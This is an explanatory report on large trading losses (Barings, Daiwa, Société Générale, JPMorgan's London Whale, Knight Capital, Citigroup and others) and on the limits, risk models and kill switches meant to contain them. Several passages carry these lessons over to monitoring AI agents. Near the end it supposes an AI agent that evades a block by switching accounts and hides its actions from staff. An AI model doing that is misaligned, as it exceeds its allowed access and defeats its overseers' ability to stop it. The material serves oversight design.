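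Kerviel's losses in 2008 have no meaningful doubling time, because the formula divides a later loss by an earlier one and he began the year with a gain. Counting that gain as a negative loss makes the ratio negative, so its logarithm has no real value, and counting it as a loss of zero makes the ratio infinite. One could measure from the first day in January when he was losing money, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the choice of day.

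His position doubled about every 24 days between late January and the end of March 2007, but projecting that rate forward would not have predicted its later size, because he twice closed the whole position. The final loss also includes the effect of price changes during the three days when the bank was selling, after the concealment had ended.

### The arithmetic of doubling up

The trader with a hidden $10 million loss, described earlier, could make up to five even bets, each for the full amount he was behind. The same reasoning works for any starting loss L and any number of bets n. Each losing bet doubles the amount he is behind, and he is ruined only if he loses all n:

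chance of ruin = (1/2)ⁿ = 1 ÷ 2ⁿ

loss if ruined = 2ⁿ × L

average loss = (1 ÷ 2ⁿ) × (2ⁿ × L) = L

Each additional doubling a trader can make halves the chance of ruin and doubles the loss if ruin comes. The average loss stays at L because the bets are fair. With five doublings, the chance of ruin is about 3 percent, so VaR at the 95 percent level for the whole series of bets would be zero. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a trader who doubles after losses has high, steady returns until the disaster, and so looks skilled.

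Brown and Steenbeek also call the disaster inevitable, but it becomes likely only if the trader keeps returning to doubling. A trader who doubles up for one episode and then stops will usually escape. If he has room for five doublings each time, 22 separate episodes give him about an even chance of ruin, since (31/32)²² ≈ 0.5. Leeson seems to have kept returning. In a passage of his memoir that Brown and Steenbeek quote, he describes turning a £6 million loss into a profit in July 1993, then needing account 88888 again "first thing on Monday morning". They found that he always recovered his losses until October 1993, which the year-end figures don't show.

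Iguchi's loss grew from $200,000 to $1.1 billion, or 12.4 doublings. A trader who starts $200,000 behind, makes fair bets, and stops at either zero or a $1.1 billion loss has a 1-in-5,500 chance of losing the $1.1 billion. Smaller stakes would take longer but would not change those odds. So either Daiwa was extraordinarily unlucky, or Iguchi's case departed from this model. He may have resumed betting after recovering his losses, and other traders may have started the same way and escaped notice. His bets may also have been worse than fair, since every trade has costs. If he had a 55% chance of losing each bet, the chance of losing 12 in a row would rise from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 1,300, and the average loss would rise to 3.1 times the original amount.

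### Did Leeson really double up?

Brown and Steenbeek tested this in two ways. They first looked for signs of a doubler in the total volume of Nikkei futures traded in Singapore. Leeson was betting that Japanese shares would rise and government bonds would fall, so they subtracted each day's return on bond futures from the return on share futures. If he was doubling up, volume should have increased after days when this difference was negative, without a matching increase after positive days.

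From November 1994 until Barings collapsed, trading volume rose after days when prices moved against Nick Leeson, as it would if he were doubling, or increasing his bets after losses. A price change one percentage point worse for him was followed by about 4,400 extra contracts the next day, in a market that averaged roughly 20,000 to 35,000 a day. But these price changes explained only about 9 percent of the variation in volume, and the data did not identify who was trading. From July to October 1994, the estimated response to bad days was nearly as large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The same test on bond futures found no sign of doubling.

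Leeson's own trades are better evidence. After January 26, 1995, his net position grew as his losses grew, and he sold modest amounts only when he was ahead. According to *Not Just One Man*, he held 27,158 Nikkei contracts on January 27 and about 60,800 on February 22.

This shows that he added to losing bets, but he may have been buying futures to hold up the Nikkei. He had sold large numbers of options that would cost Barings money if the index fell. Brown and Steenbeek checked whether his purchases pushed prices in Singapore above those in Osaka and found an average gap of less than one index point. His purchases could still have raised prices in both markets, because other traders would have bought in Osaka and sold in Singapore until the gap closed.

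### Leverage

Leverage lets a trader hold a position much larger than the cash he puts down, so a loss can multiply in days. By the end, Leeson's hidden Nikkei futures were worth about $7 billion, while *Not Just One Man* gives Barings' capital as about $615 million. A 1 percent fall in the index therefore cost the bank about $70 million, or 11 percent of its capital. At that size, a fall of about 5 percent would have doubled the loss he had at the end of 1994. The Nikkei fell 7 percent in the six days after the Kobe earthquake.

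Leeson's options made his losses accelerate. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, and as the market falls, each further point costs the seller more than the last. Brown and Steenbeek report that Leeson's options were worth about $178 million to Barings at the end of December 1994 and showed a loss of about $108 million two months later. He could have lost that $286 million without making another trade.

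A 1 percent fall would have cost about €100,000 on Kerviel's 2005 position and €490 million on his 2008 position. At the 2005 size, losing €6.4 billion would have taken 64,000 days of such falls, or about 250 years of trading.

### Who paid for the next bet

A trader who starts with a loss of L and can cover losses up to F can fund n = log₂(F ÷ L) doublings. If his employer doubles the cash available to him, he can fund one more, which halves his chance of ruin but doubles his loss if he is ruined.

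Leeson described this process in an extract from his memoir, published by The Independent as *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*. When his hidden loss was £23 million, he wrote, "I simply sold more options, asked for more funding from London" and carried the position forward. Barings' offices in London and Tokyo had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994 and about $1.2 billion by the end of February 1995. The funding grew 3.4-fold in those eight weeks, while the hidden loss grew fourfold. London could see the cash leaving, and the amount was a far better guide to the hidden loss than the time since Leeson's first false entry.

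Leeson also used false records to reduce the cash he needed. SIMEX charged margin on long positions (contracts bought) and short positions (contracts sold) separately. In an example that Brown and Steenbeek take from the Singapore inquiry, a client has sold 30,000 contracts and account 88888 has bought 27,000, so Barings owes margin on 57,000. Leeson then records a fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts from account 88888, so the account appears to hold only 1,000. The exchange knows that Barings as a whole has sold 3,000 more contracts than it has bought, so it infers a short position of 4,000 and charges margin on only 5,000 contracts. Barings could then support a position more than 11 times as large with the same cash.

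Iguchi covered his losses by selling other securities that the bank held, according to The Independent, so he didn't need to ask headquarters for money. Kerviel had the resources of a much larger bank behind him. Both his gains and his losses produced unusual cash flows, including a surplus of €1.3 billion in his main trading account around New Year 2008.

A company can set the same limit for an AI agent. If the agent has lost $100 and can lose no more than $3,200 in total, its losses can double at most five times, whether it runs for an hour or a year. The limit fails if the agent can access other money, as Iguchi could.

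### Why duration is a poor guide

Across the eight cases in the first table, the rank correlation between concealment period and final loss in dollars is about 0.4, where 1 would mean that longer deceptions always lost more money and 0 would mean no relationship. Without National Australia Bank and Petro-Diamond, which have the shortest listed periods, the correlation is about −0.5. It depends too heavily on those two cases to support a forecast, and eight scandals chosen because they were large cannot establish the general relationship.

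A trader's loss over any period is the size of the position multiplied by the price change, added up day by day. The length of concealment therefore affects the loss only through the positions the trader holds during that time. Kerviel hid his trading for about as long as Leeson did but lost several times as much, mainly because he held a far larger position at the end.

The size of the loss also affects how long the deception lasts. Leeson's concealment ended when Barings could no longer pay its margin calls, and a slower loss would have let him continue. *Operational Losses* (Morat, 2017), a study of seven large rogue-trading cases, argues that market stress both magnifies such losses and exposes them. If so, banks tend to find frauds when the losses are unusually large, and a trader who loses money slowly can go undetected for a decade.

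## The London Whale: approved trading and a changed risk model

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on positions that appeared in its books and followed a strategy its managers had approved. The trader, Bruno Iksil, was nicknamed the "London Whale" because his positions were so big (Financial Advisor, *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*). The two fullest accounts are a report that the bank's management task force published in January 2013 and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released that March.

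### The Chief Investment Office

Iksil worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office was supposed to keep the risk on this money low. From about 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. It later called these holdings the synthetic credit portfolio. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge that would make money in a credit crisis, when its loans and bonds would lose value.

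The portfolio consisted mainly of credit default swaps on groups of companies. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a company in the group defaults. Traders call this buying and selling protection. If investors become more worried about defaults, the premium on new swaps rises, so those who bought protection at the old price gain and those who sold it lose.

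The Senate investigators found that the portfolio's net notional size (the amount of debt its contracts covered after subtracting offsetting trades) grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Late that year the CIO made about $400 million when American Airlines filed for bankruptcy. In December the bank's senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine the bank's capital requirement.

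The obvious way to do this was to close some of the positions, but the CIO estimated that a substantial cut would cost around $500 million because it would have to trade at poor prices. It also wanted to keep profiting from defaults, especially after Kodak's bankruptcy in January 2012 cost it about $50 million. It decided instead to sell more protection to offset the protection it had bought. At the end of March, the portfolio's net notional size was $157 billion.

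### Why selling protection added risk

Suppose a bank buys protection on $1 billion of risky companies' debt for 5 percent a year, or $50 million. If selling protection on safer companies' debt earns only 1 percent a year, the bank has to sell protection on $5 billion to cover that cost.

These positions offset each other if premiums on the risky companies always move five times as far as premiums on the safer ones. Suppose each swap gains or loses about 4 percent of its notional size when the premium moves by one percentage point. If investors become more optimistic and the risky premium falls by 0.5 points, the bank loses $20 million on the protection it bought. The safer premium should fall by 0.1 points, which would earn the bank $20 million on the protection it sold. If it falls by only 0.05 points, the bank earns $10 million on that protection and loses $10 million overall.

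The bank could make both positions ten times larger and still pay nothing in net premiums, but the same mismatch would then cost it $100 million. Because the hedge appears free at any size, premiums don't limit how large the bank can make it.

The CIO's trades were more complicated, but they failed in a similar way. When credit markets improved in early 2012, the CIO lost more on the protection it had bought than it gained on the protection it had sold. The traders responded by selling more protection, which turned the portfolio from a bet that credit would worsen into a net bet that it would stay healthy. The bank had created the portfolio to offset its credit risk, but the portfolio was now adding to that risk.

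The CIO's positions in some of these markets were also so large that its own trading moved prices, and other firms could profit by betting that it would eventually have to sell. On March 23, Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, ordered the traders to stop trading. Most of the losses came after that, on positions they already held.

### The risk model of January 2012

The CIO had a limit of $95 million on its value at risk (VaR), the loss that its holdings should exceed on only a small share of days. The whole bank had a limit of $125 million. In mid-January the synthetic credit portfolio pushed both the CIO's and the bank's VaR over their limits, and the bank's VaR stayed over its limit for four days.

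The bank's risk managers proposed temporarily raising its VaR limit to $140 million. The email requesting approval said the CIO had developed an improved model that would cut its VaR by 44 percent. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved the increase. The new model took effect at the end of the month and reduced the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything to lower it.

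The CIO had a plausible reason for wanting a new model, since its staff thought the old one overstated the risk. But the task force found serious flaws in how the bank built and approved the replacement. The CIO employee who designed it had never developed a VaR model before. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data between them. The CIO pressed the independent group reviewing the model to finish quickly, and the task force thought this might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook problems.

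One of the spreadsheets contained an error in arithmetic. To measure how much a rate had changed, it was supposed to divide the difference between the old and new rates by their average. It divided by their sum instead:

intended change = (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

calculated change = (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change. Here are three days of invented rates:

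| Old rate | New rate | Difference | Divided by average | Divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 110 | 99 | −11 | −10.5% | −5.3% |
| 99 | 103 | 4 | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Volatility measures how widely these changes vary, so it is halved too. Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $60 million. Its VaR at the 95 percent level is about 1.645 × $60 million = $99 million, which exceeds a $95 million limit. With the error, the reported VaR is $49 million, and the traders appear to have room to nearly double their positions.

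The error may not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, even though that is also a factor of two. The task force thought the error had probably halved volatility where it occurred, but could not tell whether it affected every instrument or exactly how far it lowered the total. The new model also differed from the old one in ways its designer intended.

In April the bank reported that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million. Even the higher figure would have been a poor guide to later losses, since the portfolio lost about $400 million on April 10 alone.

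### More than 330 breaches

The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012, compared with six in the second half of 2011. About 170 came in the first quarter and another 160 in April. The breaches involved VaR, two measures of sensitivity to credit premiums, losses under simulated stress, and actual losses over a set period.

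One of the sensitivity measures estimated the effect of a rise of one-hundredth of a percentage point in every premium. The CIO exceeded its limit on this measure by 100 percent in January, 270 percent in early February and more than 1,000 percent by the middle of April. Staff argued that the measure was out of date, and the traders kept trading. The staff were partly right, because the measure assumes that all premiums rise equally. In the example above, it would show a loss of $1.6 million, even though the positions offset each other when the risky premium moves five times as far as the other. But that defense holds only if premiums move in the expected proportion, and the CIO was already losing money because they had not.

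The CIO also dismissed a warning sign in a risk measure that had no limit. The comprehensive risk measure, which banks use in calculating capital, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions. In February it reached $6.3 billion, and one of the CIO's own risk managers called the figure "garbage". The eventual loss was very close to that estimate. This was partly luck, because the measure estimates an extreme loss rather than predicting an actual one, but a figure that large deserved investigation.

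JPMorgan's managers received regular reports of the breaches. The Senate investigators concluded that the managers mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit, and that no breach led to a thorough review of the portfolio. Société Générale's staff had closed their alerts about Kerviel because he gave them false explanations, whereas the people responding to the alerts at JPMorgan already knew that the positions were large and growing.

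### Favorable marks

A mark is the price at which a bank values a position it still holds. Credit derivatives do not trade on an exchange with a single closing price, so the CIO had to choose a mark between the prices at which dealers offered to buy and sell. It normally used the midpoint, but from late January it chose marks within that range that made its losses look smaller.

In a portfolio this large, a slightly favorable mark can hide a large loss; on $100 billion of contracts, a mark that is 0.3 percent too favorable hides $300 million. For five days in March, Julien Grout, a junior trader who recorded the marks, kept a spreadsheet comparing the reported losses with the losses at midpoint prices. By March 16 the gap was $432 million. In a recorded call that day, Iksil told Grout "it's getting idiotic," complaining about the marks that their supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, wanted.

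The CIO reported a loss of $719 million for the first quarter. The bank's controllers later calculated that using midpoint prices would have increased the loss by $512 million, to about $1.2 billion. But in May they accepted the CIO's marks as consistent with industry practice, because nearly all were within the range of dealers' prices.

There were signs from outside the CIO that the marks were wrong. JPMorgan's own investment bank valued some of the same contracts differently, and the CIO's trading partners disputed how much collateral it owed them, in disputes that peaked at $690 million. On April 10 the CIO reported a loss of $6 million for the day. Ninety minutes later, after an argument between two traders, it changed the figure to $400 million.

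According to the US securities regulator, the SEC, the bank disclosed on May 10 that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. In the same quarterly report, it stated that its disclosure controls were effective. In July it withdrew its first-quarter results and reduced the quarter's revenue by $660 million. It said it had lost confidence in the marks, partly because of what the traders had said in emails and phone calls.

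### Deception, bad management or a failed hedge?

In August 2013 American prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout with fraud and falsifying records over the marks. Both denied wrongdoing. Iksil had agreed to testify in return for not being prosecuted.

The case never reached trial. A Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo, and Grout was in France, which does not extradite its citizens. In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony because of things he had recently said and written. The SEC dropped its civil case against Martin-Artajo and Grout soon afterward, so no court decided whether the marks were fraudulent.

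Iksil gave his own account in a 2016 letter to news organizations. He wrote that senior managers at the CIO had initiated, approved and monitored the strategy, and repeatedly instructed him to carry it out. He also objected that his nickname implied one person was responsible. Iksil had an interest in shifting the blame, but the documents support much of what he said about the strategy. His superiors discussed it with him and received reports on the positions, and he told a colleague in January 2012 that the size of the positions was becoming scary. This evidence does not settle how responsible he was for the marks, which he complained about but helped to produce.

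JPMorgan Chase blamed its managers. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems as "poor". The full report in January 2013 also criticized the limits, the approval of the VaR model and the weakness of the CIO's risk staff. That month, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, ordered the bank to correct these failings. The bank said many of the required actions matched recommendations from its own reviews.

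One of the bank's executives led the task force, so its conclusions about Dimon need the same caution as the Société Générale inspectors' conclusions about Kerviel's superiors. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force said its views on Dimon were consistent with his own conclusions about himself. The directors held him partly responsible, though, and halved his pay for 2012.

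The Senate investigators went further and disputed that the portfolio was a hedge by 2012. The bank could not identify which assets the portfolio was hedging or show how it had chosen the portfolio's size. Dimon told senators in June 2012 that the portfolio had come to create new risks for the bank instead of protecting it. He and the investigators therefore disagreed mainly about when it had stopped being a hedge.

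In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators and admitted to the SEC that it had broken securities law. The following month it paid $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets. The commission found that the traders had recklessly sold an enormous amount of protection at the end of February 2012, when they stood to gain from moving the price.

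These explanations are compatible, but they account for different amounts of money. The marks hid roughly $500 million to $660 million in losses at the end of March, around a tenth of the final total. They delayed the reporting of those losses but did not cause them, though accurate marks might have led Drew to stop the trading sooner. The rest of the $6.2 billion came from the size and direction of the positions, which her office knew about.

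### Changing the measure

JPMorgan lost control of the portfolio even though no rogue trader like Leeson or Kerviel was hiding it. Holmström and Milgrom's salesman neglects his records because his firm measures only his sales, but he can't change how it counts them. The CIO's staff, by contrast, designed the model that measured their risk and chose the prices used to calculate their losses. The bank could have lost control this way even if everyone had acted in good faith, because people who think a limit is too strict have much more reason to look for errors that overstate the risk than for errors that understate it.

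The bank could have limited the damage by reconsidering the limit when it changed the model. The new model gave half the old figure for the same positions, so a limit of $95 million allowed positions about twice as large. To keep the old restriction in place, the bank would have had to lower the limit to

$95 million × (66 ÷ 132) = $47.5 million

If the old model did overstate the risk, larger positions might have been acceptable. But whether to allow them was a separate decision, and someone outside the CIO should have made it.

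The same problem can arise when a company monitors AI agents. Suppose it suspends an agent after ten alerts in a day, and the team operating the agent installs a new monitor that produces half as many alerts for the same behavior. The agent can now do about twice as much of that behavior before the company suspends it, although the agent has deceived no one and the written rule is unchanged. To notice this, someone independent of the team would have to run both monitors on the same records before the company retired the old one.

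## Knight Capital and the speed of automated losses

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012, while its staff tried to find out what its software was doing. JPMorgan's managers had months to act on their limit breaches. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm, reconstructs that morning's events. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

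### The eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs, a router named SMARS, split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. A program like this has to count the shares it has already bought or sold so that it stops when the parent order is filled.

An old function in the router, Power Peg, originally kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

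In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once turned Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would turn on the new code where it was installed, but would still turn on Power Peg on any server with the old code. A technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages from July 27 and missed one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

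The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Trading began at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it cost anything. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### Forty-five minutes

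When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

Senior staff saw the problem almost at once, because large positions were building up in an account that held trades the firm could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones had come from.

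Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Undoing a recent update is a natural response to a sudden failure, but here it caused flagged orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. On average, it lost

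$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about $170,000 a second. Its positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so at the average rate it would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second.

The final loss was about 7 percent of the value of the positions. Much of it probably came from Knight's effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. A firm that drives up a price by buying is likely to sell for less than it paid.

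### Rate and time

A simple model of such a loss is

loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

If Knight had lost money at a constant $10.2 million a minute, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million.

Knight probably did not lose money at a constant rate. The failed fix would have raised the rate partway through, and a larger position is usually more expensive to sell. If the cost per share rises in proportion to the size of the position, and the position grows steadily, the total loss grows with the square of the time. Stopping after five minutes would then have limited the loss to (5 ÷ 45)² × $460 million, or about $6 million. If the router instead did most of its trading just after the market opened, stopping then would have saved less than the $409 million implied by a constant rate.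 Under any of these assumptions, Knight already knew something was wrong for most of the time when stopping the router would have reduced the loss.

The SEC criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Suppose that disconnecting a healthy router would cost $1 million in lost business, and that checking whether it is healthy takes ten minutes. If it is faulty, those ten minutes cost about $102 million. Staff should therefore disconnect it before checking if they think the chance of such a fault is more than about 1 percent. The $1 million is invented, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, the threshold would be only about 10 percent.

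The model also covers slow losses. Leeson's hidden loss grew by less than £600 a minute on average, but it continued for 32 months.

### Four other failures

Other automated trading failures differed in how long they lasted and what stopped them.

| Case | Time to stop | What stopped it | How much went through | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | About 13 minutes until trading paused | An exchange's automatic pause stopped the price fall | 35,000 of 75,000 contracts (47%) before the pause | – |
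| Knight, August 2012 | About 45 minutes | Knight stopped the router | 4 million trades, with no set end | $460 million |
| Everbright, August 2013 | About 2 minutes | A trader cancelled the orders | 7.27 billion of 23.4 billion yuan (31%) | 523 million yuan in penalties |
| HanMag, December 2013 | 143 seconds | – | 36,100 orders or 39,000 trades | 46.2 billion won |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | 13 minutes 50 seconds | The trader cancelled the orders | $1.4 billion of $444 billion (0.3%) | $48 million, plus £61.6 million in fines |

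The flash crash began with a program that did what its owner wanted. A fund manager was using it to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares, in a market that was already falling. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report's finding that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, investors other than short-term traders sold more than 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. Without the program's sales, they would have sold about 45,000, fewer than they bought, and the price might have held up, although buyers might have wanted fewer contracts at a higher price.

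At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Terrence Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the price then rose by almost 4 percent in three minutes. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the program could then sell without driving the price down. The program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

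At Everbright Securities, a large Chinese brokerage, the mistaken orders reached the exchange before anyone at the firm noticed them. On August 16, 2013, according to Ouyang's *光大乌龙指* ("Everbright's fat finger"), a trader asked a programmer how to resubmit part of an order, and the programmer pressed the button to demonstrate. The program should have bought 24 stocks, but it tried to buy 24 baskets of stocks, each worth about 1 billion yuan. In two seconds it generated 26,082 orders worth almost 300 times the trader's authorized limit of 80 million yuan. A second bug kept the limit from blocking the orders, and the firm's risk department did not monitor the trader's desk.

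The main Shanghai index rose by almost 6 percent. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* says that its staff traced the orders to Everbright at 11:06 and contacted the firm at 11:07, but the people they reached were out of the office or did not know what had happened. By Ouyang's account, the trader noticed the trades at 11:07 and rushed to cancel the orders. Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) says that the firm stopped the trading by pulling power plugs. The trader's cancellations may not account for all of the unfilled 69 percent, because the orders were of a type that trades at the five best available prices and automatically cancels the rest.

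Before announcing the mistake that afternoon, Everbright made things worse for other investors by selling index futures and funds to protect itself against a fall in prices. CNN Money's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reported that these sales earned the firm 87.2 million yuan, which the Chinese regulator confiscated as the proceeds of insider trading. Investors who had bought shares during the surge, without knowing its cause, lost money when prices fell back.

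HanMag Securities, a small Korean broker, lost less than Knight but had far less capital. An employee setting up its trading program entered zero where the formula should have divided by 365, according to PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025). The program made 39,000 losing trades in 143 seconds. The Financial Times reported that HanMag itself counted 36,100 mistaken orders, and one order can produce several trades. The New York Institute of Finance's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* put the loss at 46.2 billion won and HanMag's capital at 20 billion. If the losses came at a constant rate, they would have used up the capital in about 62 seconds (143 × 20 ÷ 46.2).

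### Citigroup's basket order

Citigroup's error was much larger in nominal value than any of these, but almost none of it reached the market. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. According to the notice published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which succeeded the FSA, the trader missed this because a price feed was down and the software substituted a price of −1. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

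The system produced 711 warnings in a window that displayed 18 at a time. The trader overrode most of them without scrolling down, which the system allowed. Another window showed a remaining value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic blocks that the trader could not override had already removed $248 billion, and others removed another $7 billion. The trading program suspended $163 billion more after it began working on the orders. The program was also designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to discover the mistake and cancel everything when it had sold only $1.4 billion.

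The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, and took another three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the orders. If losses built up at a constant rate, the delay in noticing cost about $36 million and the delay in cancelling about $12 million. The Citigroup monitoring team on duty was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team did not email them until 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which, along with the FCA, fined Citigroup, had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls in the preceding years.

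### Limits before the order and switches after it

A pre-trade limit checks an order before it leaves the firm. In the simplest version, software adds the new order to the firm's existing exposure and rejects it if the total is too large. This happens automatically, so the loss does not depend on how quickly people react. If Knight's $2 million limit had worked this way and the firm had lost the same 7 percent, the error would have cost about $140,000.

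Regulations had required American brokers to have such controls since 2011. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its systems and concluded that it complied, but the staff mainly listed existing controls and did not consider how the router might fail. Knight also did not review its controls as a whole after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by mistakenly trading on test data.

A limit can fail because it omits pending orders or applies only to each order separately. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that did not count orders still waiting to trade. At Everbright, a limit like that might have let through many of the 26,082 orders before the first trades registered. Citigroup had a limit of $2 billion on each order in a basket, but none on the whole basket. The 349 orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most could pass individually. A company that let an AI agent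 spend up to $100 at a time, with no limit on the total, would be making the same mistake.

A limit can also fail when data is missing. Citigroup's software had a warning for baskets worth more than $100 million, but without market data it could not display the basket's value. It displayed a message saying so and let the trader override the warning. A safer system would reject any order whose size it cannot calculate.

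Limits do not have to be precise to stop errors this large. Citigroup's New York desk automatically blocked any basket above $4 billion, which was 69 times what the London trader meant to sell but less than 1 percent of what the trader entered. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. The block would not have caught an order 50 times too large, however, so a loose limit still needs to be combined with monitoring.

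A kill switch cuts off a program's access to the market after something has gone wrong. Korea introduced one in 2016 that blocks a firm's trading when the firm asks, according to The Asia Business Daily. It shortens only the time needed to halt trading once the firm has decided to stop. Knight would have benefited if its staff had been willing to use one early, but HanMag would have had to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the request within about a minute to remain solvent. An automatic switch that triggers at a set loss removes this delay, but it sometimes stops a program that is working properly. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

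### Undoing the damage

Stopping a program does not always determine the final loss, because exchanges can sometimes cancel trades. The Shanghai exchange noted that American exchanges cancelled clearly mistaken trades after the flash crash, under rules they had already adopted. It refused to cancel Everbright's, partly because the individual orders had followed its rules and partly because investors who had sold at high prices would have lost out. If the share of the harm that can be reversed is s, the model becomes

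final loss = rate of harm × total time × (1 − s)

The Korean exchange did not promptly cancel HanMag's trades, and told the Financial Times that HanMag had applied to cancel only one order. Other firms in the exchange's clearing house had to cover much of the loss. Almost a decade later, Korea's Supreme Court rejected HanMag's attempt to recover 10 billion won from an American hedge fund, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*.

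For an AI agent, s depends on the task. A company can usually cancel an order for office supplies and can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, but it cannot make outsiders forget confidential data the agent has sent them.

The model assumes that the program does not respond to attempts to stop it. Power Peg was hard to stop because Knight's staff did not understand it, not because it looked for another route to the market, falsified Knight's records or behaved better while people were watching. An AI agent could respond to a blocked account by switching to another. If it has access to three accounts, and staff need five minutes to find and close each one, the harm can continue for 15 minutes instead of five. If it also conceals its actions, the time to notice could grow from minutes to months, and a fast kill switch would prevent little of the loss. A limit that the agent cannot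 change would still cap the loss from the accounts it covers.

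## How often large unauthorized losses occur, and how many stay hidden

Since 1990, five rogue traders have clearly cost their employers more than $1 billion each. Published lists give other totals because their compilers use different rules for counting cases, and no list can include traders who were never caught.

### Rules for a count

A case belongs in the count if it meets five conditions:

- An employer had authorized the person to trade.
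- The person took positions beyond that authority.
- The person hid the positions or their results from the employer.
- The employer lost more than $1 billion, at the prices of the time.
- The loss came to light in 1990 or later.

Euromoney's *Rogue trader scandals*, published after Adoboli's arrest in 2011, lists six traders, and Morat's study of the largest cases lists seven. *Rogues Gallery* (Querolo 2019) lists four traders who lost more than $1 billion and one who lost less. Applying the rules above leaves the same five people on the first two lists: Leeson and Iguchi (1995), Hamanaka (1996), Kerviel (2008) and Adoboli (2011). Querolo includes all of them except Iguchi.

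Iguchi is the least clear case of the five, because Euromoney describes his bond trades as authorized and only the losses as concealed. He still counts because he covered those losses by secretly selling other securities that the bank held, and this went well beyond his permission to trade bonds.

Several larger losses drop out.

| Loss | Amount | Why it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Amaranth, 2006 | $6.4 billion | The trader was running the hedge fund's own natural gas strategy |
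| JPMorgan, 2012 | $6.2 billion | Superiors approved the strategy |
| Archegos, 2021 | About $10 billion | The owner traded his own firm's money and deceived its lenders |
| Jane Street, 2026 | About $15 billion | The firm chose the bets itself |

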